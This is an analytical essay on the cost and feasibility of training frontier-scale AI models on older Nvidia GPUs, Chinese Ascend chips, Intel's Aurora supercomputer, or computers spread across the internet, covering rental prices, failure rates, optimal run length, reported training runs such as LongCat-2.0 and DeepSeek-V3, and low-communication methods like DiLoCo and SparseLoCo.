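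Used A100s probably cost a good deal more now than Epoch AI's depreciation rule suggests. Epoch assumes that a GPU loses 30% of its price each year, which would take an A100 from about $12,000 new to $1,400 after six years. All 464,000 would then cost $650 million. But an A100 rented out at $1.94 an hour brings in about $4,700 in 100 days, so few owners would sell one for $1,400, even after allowing for empty hours, staff and power. Epoch based its assumption on anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half price after two years, and that evidence predates the shortage of 2026.

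The buyer also needs servers and a network to connect them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that, for frontier models, chips make up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy on average, the rest of the server 29%, and the network between servers 17%. With eight chips per server, the V100 run needs about 145,000 servers and the B200 run about 8,000. Used V100s may come with their old servers, but the buyer would still have to connect 18 times as many machines, each with its own cables and switch ports.

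Buying also leaves the developer with chips that still have value when the run ends. To count only what the run uses up, Cottier and colleagues estimate the loss in value:

cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × (days of training / 365) × 0.32,

where 0.32 is the annual rate at which better chips make existing ones less valuable. A 100-day run uses up about 9% of the value, or $200 million for the B200s. If the chips are 44% of the total, the whole run costs about $450 million. The same distinction explains why they put GPT-4's final run at $40 million but the hardware behind it at $800 million. The second figure is about double the one quoted earlier for GPT-4's A100s because it includes the servers and the network.

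This method makes old chips look very cheap to anyone who already owns them, but in 2026 it leaves out the largest cost, the more than $2 billion in rent that the owner gives up by using them. If 464,000 A100s were worth only $1,400 each, the run would use up less than $60 million of their value, plus $71 million of electricity. That calculation would apply to an owner who can't rent the chips out, such as a government with a closed facility.

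### A small-scale test with consumer cards

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compares purchase prices more directly, but for much smaller models. The Brown University team asked how long academic researchers would need to train known models on hardware they could buy. They timed a few training steps on each machine with many combinations of memory-saving methods, then extrapolated from the fastest combination to a full run.

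Training Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, takes 8 days on a $130,000 machine with four H100s and 108 days on a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020. The H100 machine is 13.5 times faster but costs about 32 times as much, so the gaming cards provide more than twice as much training per dollar of hardware.

That advantage does not last as models grow. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model takes 31 days on the H100s and 1,040 days on the gaming cards, and the two machines give about the same amount of training per dollar. With 6.9 billion parameters, it takes 69 days on the H100s and 7,157 days, or almost 20 years, on the gaming cards, and the H100s give about three times as much training per dollar. Memory explains most of the change. At 16 bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 45 gigabytes, which two 24-gigabyte cards can barely hold.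 The larger one takes up 110 gigabytes, so the cards must keep fetching data from the computer's much slower main memory.

Among datacentre chips, the newer generation was cheaper even at this small scale. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with two H100s at $60,000 and one with four A100s at $85,000, and both machines take about the same time to train Pythia-1B.

### Are there enough old chips?

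Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips are in service by dividing Nvidia's datacentre revenue by estimated chip prices. It uses known clusters to work out the mix of chips, and subtracts those that have probably failed. For the V100's generation, this gives a peak of 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 2021, or about 880,000 chips. By the end of 2024 about 650,000 remained. If somebody could collect them all, the run would take six months instead of 100 days. Fewer will be working now, because most are more than five years old, which is the average GPU lifespan Epoch assumes.

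A100s are more plentiful, though estimates of their number vary. The same calculation gives 2.6 million at the end of 2024, and implies that about 2.1 million of them entered service in 2022 and 2023. In a later dataset, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped only 0.9 million in those two years, plus about 120,000 A800s, a version for the Chinese market. The two methods assume different prices. The earlier one assumes that the price falls by 30% a year, so the same revenue implies more chips. Combining the later figures with the earlier estimate for 2020 and 2021 gives about 1.7 million in total. The run would therefore need between 18% and 27% of all the A100s Nvidia has sold.

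No known owner has close to that many in one place. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s across all the clusters it tracks, less than a tenth of what the run needs. It surely misses many, since the big cloud companies don't publish everything they own. Still, a buyer would have to buy from many owners, most of whom can rent their chips out profitably.

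Newer chips are far easier to find in sufficient numbers. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China, according to figures from Huang that Epoch AI cites. The run needs less than 4% of those H100-generation chips or about 2% of the Blackwells.

Supply is much less of a problem for a smaller run. At the same utilisation, a run of GPT-4's size would take 100 days on about 49,000 V100s or 19,000 A100s. At Sarı's prices, the rent would be about $115 million on V100s or $90 million on A100s, compared with $52 million on B200s. Old chips are a realistic way to repeat the frontier runs of 2023 for somebody who can pay about twice the B200 rent.

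### More chips, more breakdowns

The time between breakdowns in a cluster is roughly

average time between failures of one chip / number of chips.

During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures, or about one every five hours. Epoch AI calculates that this equals about one failure per GPU every nine years. At that rate, a failure would interrupt the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run every 74 minutes on B200s, every 32 minutes on H100s, every 10 minutes on A100s and every 4 minutes on V100s.

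Old chips may well fail more often than that. Epoch also cites a six-year study of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs of an earlier generation, which failed once every 2.9 years on average. At that rate, there would be a V100 failure every 80 seconds.

When one chip fails, all the others have to wait. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, engineers or software replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint. If each failure set the whole cluster back three minutes, the B200 run would lose 4% of its time, the H100 run 8%, the A100 run 23% and the V100 run 42%.

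Good software can reduce these losses. A cluster that trains many copies of the model at once can drop the copy with the faulty chip and continue with the others. But this takes skilled engineers and plenty of spare machines, and the software has to handle faults hundreds of times a day. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) notes that when Meta trained OPT-175B, an earlier language model, its engineers could not keep a cluster of just 128 servers running for more than a day or two at a time. Breakdowns are probably a bigger practical obstacle to a run on a million V100s than the chips' memory or links.

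### How long chips stay in frontier use

Frontier developers usually stop using a chip long before it wears out. Epoch AI measured the time from each chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The median was 3.9 years for five datacentre chips, starting with the V100, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven earlier chips had a median of 2.6 years.

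Epoch left out any chip that had produced a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still use it for another. Seven months was longer than 95% of the gaps between frontier runs on the same chip. The result is somewhat uncertain because the sample has only five chips and Epoch could not identify the hardware behind some models, nine of which it judged could affect the result. The true figures are also slightly lower than those reported, because companies publish a model weeks or months after training it.

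These lifespans reflect developers' choices when better chips were available. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's older generations fall below half of its total installed computing power about four years after their introduction, close to the age at which developers stop using them for frontier runs. By then, a frontier run on the old chip would take up a large part of a shrinking stock, while newer chips are more plentiful.

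Chips still have value after they leave the frontier. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, says its prices for the A100's generation rose during 2025. Its co-founder Brannin McBee thinks inference was the main reason, according to PC Gamer (2026). CoreWeave profits when people believe that old GPUs keep their value, but the A100's price in Sarı's index also suggests healthy demand. The V100 has held its value less well. Sarı finds that the median hourly price for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, though the providers in the sample changed over that period.

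A100s suit inference when the model is small enough to fit on a few of them. However, SemiAnalysis reports that the largest mixture-of-experts models run best on Nvidia's newest 72-chip racks, and that H100s can offer the best value for some training work. So the strong rental market shows that old chips are useful for many smaller jobs, but it mainly raises the price for anyone who wants to gather half a million A100s for a frontier run.

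### Why not train for longer?

With half as many chips, the same run takes twice as long. The site needs half the power and breakdowns are half as frequent, but rent and electricity cost the same in total because the number of chip-hours doesn't change. The main problem is that competitors who start later can overtake.

Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and must decide when to buy chips and start. Starting early gives more time to train. Waiting gives more computing speed per dollar, since chips improve by a constant percentage each year. If g is that continuous rate of improvement and L is the length of the run, the total computation by the deadline is proportional to

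L × e^(−gL).

This is largest when L = 1/g. With their estimate of 0.281 a year for hardware, the best length is about 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and the developer mostly fixes the method at the start, so adding 0.541 a year for better methods shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Including budget growth shortens it to 6.5 months. For a developer who can add new chips during the run, the best length is 10.2 months, according to an analysis added in May 2026.

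Epoch AI now assumes that each year methods become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. On these assumptions, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. A two-year run would achieve less than half as much as a nine-month run that had the same budget and finished on the same day. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach the best length around 2027.

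Somebody who already owns old chips and cannot get new ones gains nothing by waiting for better hardware, but can still benefit from waiting for better methods. If the model is adjusted to include only the threefold yearly improvement in methods, the best length for a training run is about 11 months. In that time, 140,000 A100s could complete a run that would take 464,000 of them 100 days.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers decide this way. New chips arrive a year or two apart, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. Chips also remain useful after the run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes less than the model implies. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't fit a developer who rents a small part of the available capacity. Such a developer should wait until close to the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time.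 Developers also still train frontier models on chips that are nearly four years old, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about computation per dollar. The limit of about 9 months is more believable as a ceiling on competitive runs than as a description of how companies plan them.

A developer with no competitors to worry about can take longer to train a model. A government that didn't mind waiting, for example, could train a model of Grok 4's size on 100,000 A100s in 15 months. The site would need about 80 megawatts, and a breakdown would occur about every 48 minutes, which is less often than if H100s did the same training in 100 days. At the current rate of growth, though, the largest training runs would be nearly eight times bigger by the time it finished.

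## What has been trained on less advanced chips?

Among runs with published figures, the largest on less advanced chips each used about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's training compute and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Huawei reported one in 2025, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan reported another in June 2026. All the runs below took place on large clusters built for this kind of work, with fast links between the chips.

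| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | Huawei Ascend | 8,192 | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| TeleChat3, largest version (China Telecom, 2025) | Huawei Ascend, probably 910B | 8,192 | 1,119 billion (about 37 billion) | not in its training report | about 2.2 × 10²³ per trillion tokens |
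| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | unnamed, almost certainly Huawei Ascend | over 50,000 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | 30 or 35 trillion | 0.9 or 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Mula-7B-A1B (Intel, 2026) | Intel Ponte Vecchio | 3,072 half-chips | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion) | 4 trillion | 3 × 10²² |

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after US rules blocked sales of the H100 itself. It does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but chips in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, not 900. DeepSeek's technical report puts pretraining at 2.66 million chip-hours, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips. Each chip therefore did

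3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.66 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

or about 340 TFLOP/s. That is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, although DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in faster 8-bit numbers.

Slow links inside the server hurt tensor parallelism most, so DeepSeek didn't use it. Instead, it split the model by layer and by expert, sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and scheduled data transfers to run while the chips were calculating.

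The site that trained DeepSeek-V3 needed only about 3 megawatts of power by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, but it still had 256 matching servers on one fast network. Anyone can download the model, and many outsiders have tested it. They can't check the reported chip-hours in the same way, but the figure is plausible for a model of this size.

### Early trouble with Ascend

Huawei's Ascend 910C packages two processor dies together, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and about the speed of the older 910B.

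In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. It seems to have kept training on Nvidia chips since. According to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026), DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for inference with V4-Pro, its April 2026 flagship model.

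Huawei had already trained a large model on Ascend by then. It announced Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, in April 2025. By the usual rule its training took

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Huawei could therefore use its own chips for a training run three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but other companies needed a lot of its help. *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 数智前线, describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek began training on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, and at the peak more than a thousand Huawei engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters.

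### LongCat-2.0

Meituan started adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, using clusters of about a thousand chips. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (September 2025) describes an earlier model with 560 billion parameters, of which 27 billion are active on average. Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, so training took a little over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much.

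The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion tokens. The launch coverage by 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives more than 30 trillion. With the higher figure, the training compute is

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and with the lower one it is 8.6 × 10²⁴. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between the two.

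Meituan also claims a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day, which gives a rough speed for each chip:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × 10¹² / 86,400 seconds / 50,000 chips ≈ 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s,

or 67 TFLOP/s. This fits the other claims, because 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days and Meituan says that pretraining took a little over a month. DeepSeek got about five times as much out of each H800. LongCat's 50,000 chips together did the work of fewer than 10,000 H800s.

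At Meituan's stated rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (50,000 × 6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is nearly five years. To finish in 100 days, Meituan would need about 870,000 such chips. LongCat-2.0 has as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and Meituan calls the run "frontier-scale", but that describes the size of the model much better than the amount of compute.

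Better software could shorten those five years. Meituan's utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed that it reached, depends on which chip it used and how it counts them. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* puts the memory of each chip below 80 gigabytes. This would fit either a 910B or one of the two dies in a 910C, with a rated speed of very roughly 350 TFLOP/s. Utilisation would then be a little under a fifth, and if Meituan could raise it to a third, the run would take about two and a half years. If Meituan counts whole 910Cs, utilisation was only about a tenth, which leaves more room for improvement.

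Meituan's model card gives the length of pretraining as "millions of accelerator-hours", but 50,000 chips running for 35 days add up to 42 million. The phrase may just be imprecise. Meituan may also have used fewer chips for much of the run, since its system can add and remove them during training. In that case, each chip was faster than the calculation above suggests.

### Other runs on Chinese chips

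*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025), by a team from China Telecom and Huawei, is the most detailed account of pretraining on Ascend chips. The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 105 billion to 1,119 billion parameters, the largest on 8,192 chips. They call the chips only "Ascend NPU", but the hardware document they cite is for the 910B.

China Telecom's report includes the model's dimensions but no token count or benchmark scores. The dimensions imply that the largest version has about 37 billion active parameters, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. Each trillion training tokens would then take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so China Telecom would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to match LongCat-2.0's training compute. The run was probably much smaller than that.

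Huawei trained its openPangu 2.0 Pro on the 910B. China Telecom followed in November 2026 with Xing4.1-Preview, trained on 8,192 Huawei 910C chips. A cluster of that size seriously limits training compute. At LongCat's speed per chip, it would do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and at twice that speed about 10²⁵.

Chinese developers also train on chips from other companies. 数智前线 reports that Baidu switched on a cluster of 34,000 of its own Kunlun chips in April 2025 and used Kunlun chips to train versions of its Ernie model, including Ernie 5.1. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, and a Beijing research institute trained an 8-billion-parameter model for robots on about a thousand Moore Threads cards. Alibaba has said it will move to its own chips, and in May 2026 it released a new one for both training and inference, but the plan and the new chip are both much weaker evidence than a finished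 training run.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C

In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes how it further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. The team first continued pretraining on texts about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, then trained the model on about 10,000 worked examples. It updated every parameter, so the memory problem was as hard as in pretraining.

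Researchers from the institute, Huawei and two other organisations completed a little over 1,500 updates without an interruption, according to *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026). That is far fewer than the roughly 235,000 updates in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Nearly all of V4-Pro's knowledge also came from training done before the model reached Shenzhen, and 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek did that training on Nvidia chips.

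The work is still good evidence on how fast Ascend chips can run. The team's changes to the open-source software it started from raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%, slightly above the usual assumption of 30%. This sped up training about as much as tripling the number of chips would have. The model's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70% to 77%, by the team's own measurement.

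### How the teams made up for weaker chips

Some of the largest gains came from fixing problems that had little to do with the chips' rated speed. Ascend chips save power by slowing their clocks when running very short operators. An operator is a small program for one step of the calculation, such as multiplying two tables. Mixture-of-experts models use many short operators to send tokens to experts and collect the results, so the chips kept slowing down during training. Liu and colleagues changed the firmware to stop this, which made training on 4,096 chips 25–30% faster.

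| Change | Model | Measured gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chips from slowing down to save power | TeleChat3 | 25–30% |
| Reserve some of each server's ordinary processor cores for training | TeleChat3 | 10–15% |
| Change how servers manage memory, so that monitoring no longer causes delays | TeleChat3 | 3–5% |
| Interleave the pipeline stages and send data during calculation | TeleChat3 | about 10% |
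| Send tokens to experts in steps that follow the network's layout | TeleChat3 | about 15% |
| Link up to 48 servers into one "superpod" | LongCat-2.0 | about 30% |
| Rewrite the operators for very long texts | LongCat-2.0 | over 35% |
| All changes together | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 193% |

The gains in the table come from different starting points, so multiplying them together would be misleading. The LongCat figures are second-hand. They come from i-SCOOP and from *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account by the browser company Tabbit, which marks it as unverified.

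Liu and colleagues at China Telecom attribute part of their efficiency to TeleChat3's fewer, wider layers, which make multiplications larger and reduce idle time in the pipeline. But the largest TeleChat3 has 61 layers, as many as DeepSeek-V3, and its layers are narrower, at 5,120 numbers wide compared with 7,168. The design is not unusual for a model of this size, and the team doesn't measure its effect separately.

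Copying DeepSeek's methods was not enough, because the engineers also had to divide the work differently. With 64 gigabytes per die, the simplest way to fit V4-Pro into memory was to split every layer over four chips. The chips then spent about half their time communicating, and nearly half of that communication time went on adding up partial results and gradients. The Shenzhen team found a way to split the attention layers over only two chips and keep each expert whole. It also moved the optimiser's data to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched each part shortly before the chips needed it.

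The team chose an interleaved schedule like China Telecom's, which reduces waiting between pipeline stages, instead of DeepSeek's own pipeline schedule. DeepSeek's schedule would have required each chip to hold about twice as many parameters and gradients, and V4-Pro already filled up to 55 of each chip's 64 gigabytes. The main benefit of DeepSeek's schedule is to hide the traffic between experts, but that traffic made up less than 15% of communication time in Shenzhen because the 910C cluster has very fast links.

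Much of the remaining effort went into making up for missing software. Nvidia's users can usually download a fast operator for a new kind of layer, but Ascend's users often have to write one. One operator in V4-Pro's attention layers took 17% of the calculation time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that because the operator spent most of the time moving data. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent to rewrite such operators, and merged many of the smaller operators so that intermediate results could stay on the chip.

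Meituan also used an optimiser called Muon, which saves about 4 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter by keeping one running average instead of two for most parameters. Meituan had to write its own operators for Muon too, and there is no separate figure for how much Muon helped.

### Errors and breakdowns

New hardware can also make undetected calculation errors. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On most AI chips the order varies from run to run, which makes it hard to tell a harmless rounding difference from an error caused by a faulty chip. Meituan wrote deterministic operators, which always add in the same order and so give exactly the same result. Engineers can then repeat a calculation and treat any difference as an error.

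Liu and colleagues compared each Ascend operator with the same calculation on an ordinary processor, and accepted larger differences for operators that add up more numbers. Before one large run, they found that a model's error developed differently on Ascend than on another type of hardware. The results matched in the first forward pass but differed in the backward pass. The chips had calculated correctly, and they traced the problem to how the software applied weight decay, a small correction that keeps parameters from growing too large.

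Breakdowns are harder to judge. Meituan claims to have cut its daily failure rate by more than 70% with software that detects a fault, removes the affected chips and resumes training, but it hasn't published the rate before or after. If its chips failed as often as Meta's H100s did during the training of Llama 3.1, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every hour and a half. Meituan also reports no "rollbacks", meaning it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because the model itself had gone wrong. If true, this is impressive for a cluster of this size.

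### What outsiders have been able to check

Meituan has not named its chip supplier. Shen reports that the company used Huawei's communication library, which carries data between Ascend chips, and an unnamed source told 数智前线 that the cluster uses Ascend chips. The superpods of up to 48 servers suggest that the chips are Ascend 910Cs, because Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 of those chips in 48 servers.

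The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that nobody could download LongCat-2.0 at launch. Meituan released the parameters on 6 July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026). Outsiders can now test what the model can do, but the parameters contain no proof of which chips trained it, how many there were or how long they ran. Meituan is still the only source for those details.

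Meituan also produced the benchmark scores in the launch announcement. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, it reports 59.5% for LongCat-2.0, 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. A lead of one or two points on a test that the developer ran itself is weak evidence. In the same results, LongCat-2.0 scores below the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and below GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in following instructions and answering science questions. Learning from other companies' models can also raise scores, so even a confirmed score would not show how much the training hardware contributed.

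Developers did use the model heavily before they knew who had made it. Under the name Owl Alpha, it processed about 10 trillion tokens a month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But it was free at the time, which must explain some of its popularity.

Models "trained on Chinese chips" may also have relied on foreign parts, because many Ascend chips contain them. In 2025 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan in several samples of the 910C. The high-bandwidth memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. No developer has disclosed where the dies and memory in its cluster came from. The runs on Ascend are good evidence that Huawei can design a chip and software that train large models, but much weaker evidence that Chinese factories could make 50,000 such chips without foreign parts.

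### Training on a scientific supercomputer

Intel has tried similar training on Aurora, a supercomputer that Argonne National Laboratory in the United States uses for science. Aurora has 127,488 GPU "tiles", each of which is half of an Intel Ponte Vecchio chip and has 64 gigabytes of memory. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues trained a series of models called Mula there, as they describe in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026).

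They fully trained the two smallest models, on 4 trillion tokens with 3,072 tiles. One of these, Mula-7B-A1B, has the same design as OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and was trained on the same text. It averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, against 68.5% for OLMoE, which had gone through the text 1.3 times rather than once. The similar scores suggest that Intel's chips and software train a model correctly. But the run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

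The largest model, with 220 billion parameters and 10 billion active, was mainly a test of scale. Vooturi and colleagues trained it on only 100 billion tokens and measured how training speed changed as they added tiles. At 12,288 tiles, each tile ran at about 90% of its speed at 384 tiles. Most of the slowdown appeared once they passed a thousand tiles, and speed per tile stayed nearly flat after that.

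This 90% compares the large cluster with a small one made of the same chips. It is different from utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed actually reached, which Vooturi and colleagues don't report for either cluster. They also enlarged the batch as they added tiles, so each tile's share of the work did not shrink. With a fixed batch, the efficiency would probably have fallen sooner. The 12,288 tiles are less than a tenth of Aurora, so the test doesn't show how well the whole machine would work on a single model.

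Like the Chinese teams, Intel's engineers had to write much of the software themselves. Their code for the expert layers and the optimiser sped up training by 35–71%, depending on the model. They also kept spare servers ready in every run. When a server crashed or began to produce invalid numbers, the software replaced it with a spare and restarted the run.

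## Can computers spread across the internet replace a datacentre?

People have trained models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet, but these runs used at most about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The same methods could probably work for much larger models. However, most participants contributed servers full of datacentre GPUs, not home computers, and no network has come close to gathering enough of these servers for a frontier run.

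### Why the ordinary method fails

Even data parallelism, with its single exchange of gradients per update, needs far too much communication for a home connection. Epoch AI works through the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3 and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. For each update, a computer has to send and receive 671 billion gradients of 32 bits each, which takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits / (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days.

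The run has about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. Adding computers doesn't help, because each still has to exchange a full set of gradients. If every exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

Low-communication training methods reduce the data sent between computers by exchanging updates rarely and in compressed form. Most of these methods make the model slightly worse for the same amount of compute.

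### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own text for a fixed number of updates, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, or outer gradient, sums up everything that changed during the inner steps.
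4. The groups average their outer gradients and use the result to update the shared model. This outer step also has momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier outer steps. Momentum gives a much better model than simply averaging the groups' parameters.
5. Every group copies the updated model and starts the next round.

With 500 inner steps, the groups exchange data 500 times less often, which would cut the 5,000 years to 10. Douillard and colleagues report that a model trained this way across eight groups did as well as one trained the ordinary way.

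In later experiments, splitting training between groups of computers made models slightly worse at most. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best settings for both split and ordinary training, and used 30 inner steps between synchronisations. With eight groups, the loss (which is higher when a model predicts the next token less well) was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. Fewer groups did better, and at 10 billion parameters the loss was 0.3% higher with four groups and 0.2% lower with two.

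Even a small increase in loss takes a lot of compute to undo. Epoch AI reads these results as showing that going from one group to eight costs as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. This roughly matches a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, in which the loss is proportional to

(number of parameters)^−0.0985 × (number of groups)^0.0116.

Going from one group to eight raises the loss by 2.4%, and a model would need 28% more parameters to make up for it. At 20 tokens per parameter, training that larger model takes about 1.6 times as much compute. The penalty shrinks as models grow. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, closing the measured gap between eight groups and ordinary training would take only about 25% more compute.

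Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 groups and estimates that training would take six times as much compute. This estimate is little more than a guess, because Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight groups.

Exchanging updates less often is not enough on its own to train a frontier-sized model over home connections. Charles and colleagues simulated the connection speed needed to keep chips calculating half the time while training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo, with updates exchanged every 300 steps, needed 1.7 gigabits per second, still nearly 30 times Epoch AI's figure for a home connection.

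### Making each update smaller

The simplest way to shrink an update is to send less precise numbers, which engineers call quantisation. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the data to a quarter, and using 4 bits cuts it to an eighth. Another way is to send only the largest changes.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined both with DiLoCo's rounds. Their method, SparseLoCo, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes

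64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for the full update. That is a 146-fold saving.

Throwing away 98% of the changes would normally damage training. SparseLoCo limits the damage with error feedback, in which each group stores whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction therefore grows until it is large enough to send.

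In the DeepSeek-V3 example, 30 inner steps and this compression would together cut the 5,000 years to a little over one. With 500 inner steps, the time would fall to less than a month, but the model would probably be worse. Charles and colleagues found that the loss rises as groups train alone for longer, though less for larger models.

The loss of quality from compression is harder to estimate. Epoch AI describes the combined harm from these methods as moderate. In small experiments, Lidin and colleagues got higher scores on some benchmarks than with ordinary training, but they were testing their own method.

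### Sending updates during training

In plain DiLoCo, every group stops training to send its whole update at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times. With 24 fragments and 24 inner steps, for example, a group sends one fragment per step. It keeps training while the fragment is being sent, and merges the shared version of that fragment into its own a few steps later.

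Streaming sends the same total amount of data, but it works over a slower connection and the chips spend less time waiting. Epoch AI estimates that combining streaming with DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers reduces the required connection speed about 100-fold.

The shared version of the model is slightly out of date when it arrives. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports that short delays make little difference to quality. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when the update was not divided into fragments, a delay of five steps caused the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to break down, after about 900 steps with one choice of settings and about 500 with another. Methods that work in one combination may therefore fail in another, which is a reason to be cautious about multiplying their savings together.

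### Splitting the model itself

All of these methods require each group to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, which would fill 134 H100s, so a home computer could not be a group on its own, however fast its connection.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each computer only a few layers. A model with 72 billion parameters in 80 layers has roughly 0.9 billion parameters per layer. Training one layer takes about 14 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 4090. The card then has to send two sets of numbers per token, one forward and one back. Suppose that each layer is 8,192 numbers wide and each number has 16 bits. A 60-megabit line can then handle

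60 × 10⁶ / (2 × 8,192 × 16) ≈ 230 tokens per second,

and a run of 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 150 years. Several such chains could work in parallel, but they would then have to exchange gradients with each other as well.

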